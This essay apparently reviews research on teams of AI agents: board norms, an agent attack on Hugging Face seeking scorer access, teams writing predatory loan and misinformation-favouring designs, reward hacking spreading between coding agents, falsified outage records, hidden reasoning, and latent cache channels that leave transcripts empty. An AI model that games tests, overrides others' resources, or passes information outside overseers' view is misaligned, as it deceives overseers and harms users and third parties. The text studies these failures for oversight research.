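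The agents also developed rules for shared property, with words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, an item disappeared and its owner, the only agent supposed to change it, was not answering. A second agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the item when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a colleague vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead.

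One agent noted that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to keep to it, and another was angry that somebody had overridden its own hold. They seem to have had views about what agents on the board ought to do, which is much closer to a norm than agreement on a letter is. By the criteria for organisationality, the agents' decisions were clearly linked, and many agents wrote of the board as a "collective".

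Conventions didn't always catch on at once. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, probably without having seen the first mailbox, and others gradually copied it. The repeated invention may be another effect of using copies of one model. The later copying is better evidence that the board was shaping behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

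The logs also contain a few accidental replacement tests, though none is well controlled. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same impossible exercise and a larger budget, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. After the period that METR studied, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. In both cases, new members picked something up from the written record. But the newcomer would probably have wanted to trick the scorer even if the board had been empty, because it had the same exercise as the founder. The attack on Hugging Face faded after all its main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, perhaps because it depended on those particular agents, or perhaps because it had failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

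Some agents risked their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. This is the strongest reason to suspect that the group had its own aim. One agent wrote in its private reasoning, "We should obey collective." Another calculated that it already had almost no chance of passing, so it had little to lose.

The motives for the attack look more ordinary. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, allowing more than one motive for each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, and that this model tended to help whoever asked, could have predicted most of what happened without assuming a group aim. The spread of cheating from one agent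 to another doesn't require a group aim either.

In the Fortune commentary *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm and were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community". The agents' logs do show norms, sacrifices and lasting conventions like a tribe's. They contain no evidence about consciousness, because an agent that writes "we" and "the collective" may only be using the usual words for a group.

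### From integration to an aim

The bug hunters, the game builders and the agents on the OpenAI message board were all integrated to some degree, but measuring integration more precisely would not show what a group is trying to do. In Riedl's formula, the researcher has to choose V before calculating anything. Riedl chose the gap between the group's total and the target because the game's instructions already set closing that gap as the goal.

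Someone studying the loan team could just as well let V be the length of the bank's Monday phone queue. The agents' work taken together might predict that length much better than any one agent's work does, and the team would then count as integrated with respect to a mere side effect.

A researcher would learn more by testing whether a group corrects a disturbance, which would be easy in the guessing game. Halfway through, Riedl could move the hidden target from 500 to 600 without telling the agents. The group would be following its instructions if its guesses rose to 600. But if they kept returning to 500, despite the agents being told "too low" every time, that would need another explanation. The next step would be to replace the agents and see whether the new ones also returned to 500.

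## Why teams behave differently from the agents in them

Agents that guess numbers or agree on letters have little chance to harm anyone. Shen and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent on the same model, using tasks in which agents could get a client a better result by making other people worse off. With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the teams got better results for the client than the single agent did, and worse results for everyone else.

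### Twelve tasks with a conflict in them

Ten of the 12 tasks went to the simulated consultancy. Shen and colleagues modelled each on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so each client is tempted to do something a regulator has accused a real company of doing. The loan task follows the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it charged minority borrowers higher interest and fees. In the agents' version, a bank explains that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who extend their loans or pay late fees. It asks for a strategy that targets the most profitable customers and that it can defend against accusations of predatory lending.

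The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager splits up the job and coding agents write the parts and approve one another's work. In one task, the team builds a program that recommends 50 news articles. The program should attract at least five million views while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent, but false articles in the data tend to attract more views. In the other task, the team builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs eight times as much as discharge, so the program can save money by missing cases. In each task, no program can meet both targets, so the agents have to decide which one to favour.

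The researchers scored the software by running it on new data and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases. Proposals required judgement, so language models graded them from 1 to 7 on business and ethics criteria. The business criteria came from consulting competitions and included how specific the advice was and how soon it would bring benefits. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. A high ethics score therefore means that a proposal fits Anthropic's specification, not necessarily that it is ethical.

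With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams on the consulting tasks. The single agents refused more often, and refusals earned nearly full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. On the loan task, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The single agent offered the bank a programme to improve customers' financial health. The team suggested finding customers through low-income postcodes and selling them loans with automatic offers to refinance after 18 months.

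Language-model graders might give proposals higher scores just for cautious wording. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and told them to judge what would happen if a company followed the advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited as an expert in ethics, so any single rating may be unreliable. But cautious wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between teams and single agents.

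### What nobody wrote into the subtask

Shen and colleagues found two main explanations in the transcripts. The first is that a requirement tends to get lost when a manager splits up a task and leaves the requirement out of the subtasks. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or project revenue usually did so without raising any. A single agent received the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly.

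The software showed a similar pattern. Of 50 single-agent news programs, 30 combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Of 50 team programs, 37 relied on the language model alone.

In one run, the single agent ranked articles by

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so an article that was almost certainly false lost about 70 per cent of its score. A fifth of the articles it recommended were false. In the team's version, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles by

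score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

This put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88 per cent of those recommended were false. Shen and colleagues blame the division of work, since neither agent could see enough of the other's part to notice the contradiction.

The team's program attracted 4.1 million views, against the single agent's 2.7 million, only because false articles happened to be popular. The team's formula has no term for views, so the difference doesn't show that the team promised one thing and pursued another. The documentation also describes a tool for detecting misinformation, which ought to put the most suspicious articles first. The coding agent may simply have written a ranking that suits a detector but not this product.

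### Objections that never reached the client

The other explanation is that warnings didn't spread. The consultancy's agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal worked mostly from the contributions of agents that had no objection.

Some objections did get through, but as ways of protecting the plan. The team's loan proposal includes a "compliance documentation framework", which Shen and colleagues trace to agents' ethical concerns. It advises the bank to describe the targeting as expanded access to credit and to keep records for its defence against regulators. Shen and colleagues think the agents' training to be helpful contributes to objections taking this form, because an agent that dislikes a colleague's idea tends to add a caveat instead of rejecting it.

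In the software team, agents deferred to one another. An agent writing an evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had already written a more balanced ranking, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were hostile to ethics. In Anthropic's test of pooled knowledge, groups of agents running on most models failed to use facts that only one member held. An ethical objection raised by only one agent may fail for the same reason.

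Changing the consultancy's structure did little to help. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions with three to 16 agents and different hierarchies and contact lists. The scores depended much more on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

### Newer models and other companies' models

The gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

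| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

A smaller gap could mean that teams improved or that single agents got worse. In the consulting and sepsis tasks, single agents scored about the same on both models, so the gap shrank because teams improved. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.213, so the gap did not change. Better training of the individual model can therefore carry over to a team, but it doesn't always.

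Results were less consistent with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored as badly for ethics as the teams did, which left little room for a difference. Agents on GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, so that comparison reflects formatting errors more than ethics. OpenAI doesn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded the proposals against OpenAI's published specification. They found a difference in only some scenarios, including the loan task.

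An earlier workshop version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The later version changed "are" to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

Later results suggest that the gap isn't limited to old models. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues ran the two software tasks on five Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The same model had the smallest gap of the five on the news task, at 3 points, and Opus 4.1 had a gap of only about 5 points on sepsis. These teams were organised slightly differently from the original ones, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier results. Nobody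 could have predicted the gaps from how well the models behaved alone. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for others to deal with.

### The missing cause of an outage

A team can also lose a fact that no agent is trying to hide. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan describes a simulated service company run by five agents, each responsible for one area, such as finance or engineering. An outage affects an important customer, and evidence about the cause arrives over several rounds.

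A decision to hold back an approval helped cause the outage. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and didn't mention the decision. The engineering agent read this and wrote about the order of releases. The operations agent read engineering's version and marked the job as under observation. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. Its billing system had also stopped the clock that determines whether a customer gets a credit, although the outage had lasted long enough for one.

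All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting anything. When Krishnan ran a single agent through the same scenario, its records stayed accurate.

This closely resembles the invented loan team, whose summary left out the compliance agent's question. In the Montreal School's terms, each text became the material for the next, and the awkward part was dropped. Krishnan blames this on agents' reluctance to go beyond their job descriptions, and criticises developers who build a team by giving agents titles such as chief executive and security researcher.

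The experiment supports Shen and colleagues, but it isn't a replication, because it uses a different task and doesn't refer to their study. Krishnan also says it was hard to make the agents fail. They behaved well when the scenario looked like a test of lying, and when the serious evidence was easy to see from the start. Several attempts failed because every agent could read the same memo, which made the company behave like "a group editing one note". Krishnan kept adjusting the setting until the records drifted. He reports "multiple cases" of this but no rate, so the experiment shows that a team of honest agents can produce a false record, but not how often one would.

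Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which the goals were bound to conflict, so their results provide little evidence about teams that don't have to choose between goals.

### How cheating spreads

Splitting up the work can't explain every difference between teams and single agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a whole programming problem and an explicit rule against cheating, but many cheated anyway after seeing a teammate do it.

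Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six main models, with 20,111 agents in total, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

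Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent in the first round when working in teams of four and 16. The teams shared a record of submitted code, but it was still empty in that round. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence explained that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents that received it, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 team agents that didn't.

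The record had a much larger effect once it contained a cheat. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

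Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission to cheat and learn how from the code. In one experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared to be a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when the same code appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having an approved example in the context window, whoever wrote it.

Warnings worked better here than in the consultancy if they came early and in the right place. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule held cheating to 20 per cent. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the same warning. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

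Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

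The habit of cheating did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which is close to a replacement test, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so little of the habit carried over.

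Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models in a way that taught them to cheat, and found that the cheating spread to stronger commercial models. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in that study, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Claude models resist cheating in general.

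### A separate agent for every user

Unlike a consultancy's agents, which work for the same client, the agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied each work for a different person while drawing on a resource they all need. The researchers compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, and usually did worse still when they couldn't send messages.

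In one setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for a team that could talk and 7 per cent for a silent team. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

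In a second setting, four programmers tried to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. The Opus 5 team achieved 81 per cent of the best result and the coordinator 92 per cent. The coordinator nearly always put the most valuable changes first, but the team's order had little to do with value.

The third setting was a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.5 per cent of patients and the coordinator with 84.3 per cent. Talking seems to have made things worse. In the runs that allowed a direct comparison, the silent team succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time and the talking team 69.5 per cent. The silent agents could still coordinate by reading shared patient notes. Missing information usually wasn't the problem. When the details of an urgent case came in over several calls and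 the Opus 5 team failed the patient, at least one agent had all the details by the end 80 per cent of the time.

In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In almost every case, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the final order. But messages could wait in a queue while that agent was working, and the request had entered its context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

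These comparisons favour the coordinator, which has every user's request in one context window. The measure of success also leaves out some things users would care about. In the budget setting, agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

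Several fixes worked well. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent with instructions to put valuable jobs first. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent after the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.

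### A trade-off that nobody chose

The goal of profit came from the client, although the consultancy can look as if it wanted profit more than its members did. The bank said which customers earned it the most and asked for help in targeting them, and the single agent was the one that departed from this request. In the news task, the instructions set a target for views. Both tasks therefore assigned the business goal, so it fails the test that a team's own goal must be one nobody assigned.

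The case for treating the trade-off as the group's own is stronger. Nobody told the agents how much harm to accept for a given profit, and the same model accepted much less when it worked alone. Preferences include how much of one thing to give up for another, so a team that consistently put profit ahead of borrowers would have something like a preference that its members lacked. It would resemble the three agents whose vote released a program that none of them thought was ready.

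But a group can shift away from its members' preferences without having a goal. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated agents that each tried to match a partner's choice of word. When the words were "straight" and "gay", a Llama agent with no history leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), some groups that would favour one opinion if their members started evenly split adopted the opposite one when enough members held it at the start. Both shifts came from agents responding to one another.

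Moral discussion is closer to what happened in the consultancy. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model discuss dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. All six models rated this kind of direct harm as more acceptable after group discussion than alone, although GPT-4.1 shifted clearly only in groups of three. Every agent saw the whole dilemma and none had a business goal, so neither a split task nor a client's wishes can explain the change. Discussion alone can evidently change how a group weighs harm against benefit. But these groups became more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many, which is quite different from sacrificing borrowers for the good of a bank.

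A goal of the group's own should also persist when the model or instructions change, but the evidence mostly suggests that the trade-off does not. Changing the model from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 almost removed it from the consulting proposals. In the clinic, where the teams had neglected urgent patients, Paliskara and colleagues needed only a few instructions to raise the teams' performance above the coordinator's on both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Srinivasan and colleagues also brought most teams close to the single agent's behaviour by writing down the safety requirement and making one agent responsible for it. If stating a missing requirement removes an apparent preference, the behaviour probably came from an omission.

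Teams did badly in the shared budget and the clinic, where a general drive for results should also have helped them. Across these studies, teams tended to lose whatever no agent had the job of looking after. This was the borrowers' interests in the loan task, the cause of the outage in Krishnan's company, and the combined value of everyone's jobs in the shared budget. The cheating in Vaid's teams has a different explanation, because every agent had the rule in its own instructions, but permission from the record is enough to explain it.

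The exclusion of objectors is still the best evidence for a group goal, although the agents may only have been dropping colleagues who didn't help with their own tasks. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having objectors keep supplying useful figures while objecting. If the other agents kept writing to them, the earlier exclusions were probably just about getting the work done. If the other agents still dropped them, something in the team would be shielding the proposal from criticism, and it would be worth replacing the remaining agents to see whether the new ones did the same.

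## What a transcript records and what it leaves out

An overseer who had only the emails from Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy could see that agents stopped writing to others who objected, but would have to guess why. The reason depends on what each agent had in its context window, what it wrote in its private reasoning and what its training inclined it to do.

### Six layers behind a team's conduct

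In the invented loan team, facts about who decided what would be spread over six layers.

| Layer | What it holds | What the transcript shows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The budget agent's refusal to pay for text messages, and the compliance agent's unanswered question | Everything, if the software keeps the channel |
| Shared files and memory | The four-line summary that became the plan | Mentions of the plan, but not its wording or its gaps |
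| Tool calls | The command that sent the letters to the printer | Only what agents report having done |
| Private reasoning | The compliance agent's stated grounds for approving the letter | Nothing |
| Model weights | Habits from training, such as deferring to a written plan | Only the resulting behaviour |
| Software that controls access | The overnight restart, and the list of agents that can save files | Almost nothing |

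Messages contain most of a team's open decisions and objections, and nearly all of its promises. They show less reliably who has authority, because an automatic plan approval in Claude Code, for example, can look like a manager's decision.

Short messages also rely on earlier ones. Sander and colleagues examined nine protocols (shared rules for how programs format and exchange messages) and found that all those for communication between agents keep track of the session so far. The recipient can therefore follow an instruction like "Yes, same as before", which someone who reads only that message could not understand.

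A shared file can turn a passing remark into a lasting decision, as the loan team's summary did, without showing what its author left out. The compliance agent's question appeared in the old channel but not in the summary, so an overseer would have to compare the two to notice that it had been dropped.

Tool calls are usually the best evidence of what agents did. If the writing agent reports checking every address, the log of its commands shows whether it ever opened the mailing list. The log is weaker evidence of who authorised an action, because a command looks the same whether a colleague asked for it or the agent decided on it alone.

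The software that controls access is easy to forget because it takes no part in the conversation. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "context engineering" to mean finding, compressing and arranging the information that a model receives. After reviewing more than 1,400 papers, it concludes that this information fundamentally determines how well a model performs. A transcript can mislead readers about what information an agent received. In Paliskara and colleagues' group meals, a special request sat unread in a queue. A reader of the transcript would have seen a request followed by an order that ignored it, and would probably have blamed the agent.

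### Promises that an observer can check

The strongest argument for reading messages predates language models. In the 1990s, designers of software agents wanted a common language so that agents from different companies could interact. Sander and colleagues describe two attempts, KQML and the FIPA Agent Communication Language, which label messages by what they do, such as asking or telling. The definitions of these acts usually referred to the agents' states of mind. Under one definition, an agent could inform another that it was raining only if it believed this and could establish that the other agent did not.

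The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that definitions based on agents' beliefs and intentions are useless as a standard, because nobody can test whether an agent complies. Most programs contain nothing labelled "beliefs", and two programs with the same entries under that label can behave quite differently. A designer could declare an agent sincere, and no outsider could show otherwise. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* makes the same objection to using these definitions in most practical systems, where agents act independently, differ in design, and have beliefs and intentions that nobody can determine in a uniform way.

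Singh proposed instead that a message be defined by what it publicly commits an agent to. For example, a selling agent that quotes a price has to honour it if the buyer replies in time, whatever the seller believes or intends. An agent takes on such commitments with its role, and the group's designers publish them in advance. An outsider can then use the agent's messages to test whether it keeps its commitments, without seeing its code.

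Singh's approach suits language models well. Gilbert's theory of joint commitment left it unclear whether an agent that writes "I'll take the tests" is ready to be bound. On Singh's approach, an overseer doesn't have to settle that, because the agent is obliged to do the tests either way.

A common way to write a commitment is C(x, y, p, q), which means that agent x is committed to agent y to bring about q if p holds. Suppose the loan team's budget agent needs the final mailing list. The last three rows of the table are alternative endings.

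| Event | Where it shows | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The budget agent asks the research agent for the list by noon | Channel | None yet, unless the team's rules oblige agents to meet requests |
| The research agent agrees | Channel | Created |
| The research agent saves the list at 11.40 | Folder | Discharged |
| Noon passes and there is no list | Folder and clock | Broken |
| The budget agent replies at 11.30 that last month's list will do | Channel | Released |

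The research agent's reply creates C(research, budget, true, list saved by noon), where "true" means the promise has no condition. If the compliance agent offers to approve the letter once the interest rate is in the first paragraph, it creates a conditional promise, C(compliance, writing, rate in first paragraph, approval). The writing agent can then make the approval due by moving the rate there, without sending another message.

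Tracking commitments also handles unexpected actions better than following a fixed script does. In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh object that traditional protocols list the legal sequences of actions without defining what the actions mean. If a script allowed only a request, an agreement and a delivery, in that order, it would be an error for the research agent to save the list before anyone asked for it. Under a system that tracks commitments, saving the list early is acceptable because nobody owes anything afterwards.

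But an observer often can't check a promise from the channel alone. If the research agent writes "done" without saving the list, its messages look the same as if it had saved it, so the observer has to look in the folder too. The same goes for the news software in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where one agent's code contradicted another's documentation. Singh's argument therefore supports reading the whole public record, not only the messages. The Montreal School, which locates meaning in practices, would also want to know what the agents then did with the list.

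Commitments are also hard to identify in ordinary language. Singh had in mind groups with published rules about what counts as a commitment, but teams of language-model agents seldom have them. "I'll look into it" might be a promise to report back or a polite way to end the exchange. An overseer's count of broken promises will therefore depend on how they interpret such phrases.

### What agents never say

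An overseer who tracks commitments can detect one kind of omission, a promise that an agent fails to keep. This doesn't help with the compliance agent's question about targeting overdrawn customers. No agent had promised to answer it, so leaving it out of the summary broke no commitment. The bank could require the team to answer every compliance question before sending a letter. A missing answer would then be a breach that an overseer could search for.

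Other facts, such as a setting that lets only the research agent save files, go unmentioned because no agent has reason to bring them up. Someone reading the messages might attribute that agent's influence over the plan to good arguments. Agents can also give their words meanings that a human reader misses, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes.

Shared training is even harder to see, because it can make agents act alike when they have never exchanged a message. Anthropic's rival sellers could at least respond to a public listings board when they matched prices. The 18 agents that chose the same name for their copies of a game probably did so only because of their shared training, which does not appear in any log of the team's work.

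Copies of one model may all defer to a written plan from the start. If they also write "agreed" to one another, the transcript will look like a record of persuasion, even though every agent would have done the same without the messages. An overseer can check for this by running the agents separately, with the same instructions but no way to message each other. Any agreement that remains in those runs did not come from the conversation.

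### How far private reasoning explains an agent

Private reasoning would seem to fill the gap, since it often contains motives that agents don't share. In its private reasoning, one of Anthropic's feuding agents called its own peace proposal "self-serving", and METR used agents' reasoning to work out why they had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

This text is worth taking seriously because the standard architectures of leading models can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). A model that needs a complicated plan to do harm therefore has to write much of the plan where a monitor can read it. The Forum warns that harm requiring no complex reasoning is an exception, and that very advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions.

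The exception for simple harms matters a lot for teams, because an agent can approve a colleague's code without comment, or leave a line out of a summary, with hardly any thought. In Krishnan's simulated service company, slight rewording by each agent was enough to remove the cause of the outage from the reports. Even complete and honest private reasoning might not mention the omission, because no agent needed to reason about it.

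A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. Experimenters have tested this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, acknowledged using the hints 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to Foxxelabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*. Foxxelabs concludes that the models routinely hide their reasoning, but the result doesn't establish that, since a model can follow a hint without wanting to conceal it. Still, given these figures, the absence of a motive from the text is only weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

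Both of those models are old, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. Redwood Research notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's previous models. The cause is unclear, but Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with a change in architecture that lets the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Models like that could also become harder to understand if their reasoning drifts further from human patterns of thought. Ward, Gould and Woodruff suggest in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this might happen because the human writing the models learned from would no longer constrain their reasoning.

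Private reasoning is therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for ruling one out. If the compliance agent wrote "I'm approving this because the plan says so", an overseer would have evidence that it was deferring to the plan. If it wrote only "rate is in paragraph one, approve", it might still have been deferring.

### Agents that pass on internal states

All of this assumes that agents communicate in words, but some researchers are trying to let them communicate without words. For each fragment of text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to choose the next fragment. The chosen fragment leaves out most of the detail in the vector. The model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for everything it has processed so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new fragment. One agent can send its vectors or its cache directly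 to another without turning them into text.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, and computes a vector h.
2. Instead of choosing a word, the software converts h into the form of an input, e = hWₐ, where Wₐ is a fixed table of numbers calculated from the model itself. It feeds e back into the planner and repeats this for up to 80 steps.
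3. The software copies the planner's cache and places it in front of the critic's, as if the critic had already done the planner's thinking.
4. The critic and the refiner work in the same way, and only the solver writes an answer in words.

The agents need no extra training for this, because they run on the same model and so store information in the same form.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in maths, science, common sense and programming. It beat a single model by 14.6 per cent on average, but most of that gain came from using a team. It beat teams arranged the same way that exchanged text by 2.8 per cent when the agents worked in sequence, and by 4.6 per cent when specialists reported to a summariser. It was also about four times as fast as the text teams and generated 71 to 84 per cent less text. Zou and colleagues calculate that, for the largest model they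 tested, reasoning in vectors could in theory be 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text, so the practical benefit was a small fraction of the theoretical one.

Different models store information differently, so one can't normally use another's cache. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a small network to translate. Both models read the same question, and at each layer n the receiving model's cache Cₙ becomes

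Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ),

where Sₙ is the matching part of the other model's cache and Fₙ is the trained translator. A switch at each layer decides whether to add the translated part at all. The method scored about 3 to 5 per cent higher than exchanging text and was 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds, most of which the first model spent writing its message, and the cache exchange took less than half a second.

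One of the models in these tests could barely follow instructions. Alone, it scored between 1 and 6 per cent on the four sets of questions, but its cache helped the other model do better. A reader who judged the model by what it wrote would have thought it had nothing to contribute. More recently, *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blended the caches of larger and smaller models without training a translator, although this works only if the caches have the same dimensions.

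Higher scores don't prove that the agents are exchanging information. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiving agent the wrong cache. In one test of LatentMAS, the sending agent saw four invented facts and the receiver saw only a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, agents on one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, they got 23 to 25 per cent right, about what guessing would give. When the cache came from a different question, nearly two thirds of their answers matched the wrong set of facts, which shows that the receiver was using the cache.

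The content of the cache mattered much less on ordinary test questions. On school maths problems, the same model scored 93.7 per cent with either the right cache or one from another problem. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping it for the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver could evidently answer these questions without the information in the cache, and mostly just needed the cache to be well formed. Cheng and colleagues also tried the released version of Cache-to-Cache on the invented facts, and detected no transfer of the facts themselves. They tested only one configuration, so a retrained version might do better.

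The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that agents communicate better without words, but the test with invented facts should still concern an overseer, because it shows that one agent can pass private information to another perfectly while the transcript stays empty. Fu and colleagues list this as a possible benefit, because agents could work together without exposing what they share. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that turns the internal states into readable text, but an overseer who used it would need some evidence that this translation was complete.

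Redwood Research has proposed a measure of how much a system can work out between one piece of readable text and the next. It counts the longest chain of calculations that never passes through words. For a standard model, the length is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17),

where d is the length of the model's vectors and n is the number of text fragments in its context, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 fragments has a depth of 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. A team of such agents that talks in text has the same depth, however many agents there are and however long they talk, because every message brings the chain to an end. If three of them each took 40 steps in the manner of LatentMAS before a fourth wrote the answer, the depth would be nearly 400,000. Redwood found no open text-reasoning model above 17,000.

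The measure depends only on how a system is built, and it counts any ordinary text as readable even if training has made it obscure. It still quantifies what an overseer gains when agents communicate in words. Each message is a point at which somebody could, in principle, see what one agent is passing to the next.

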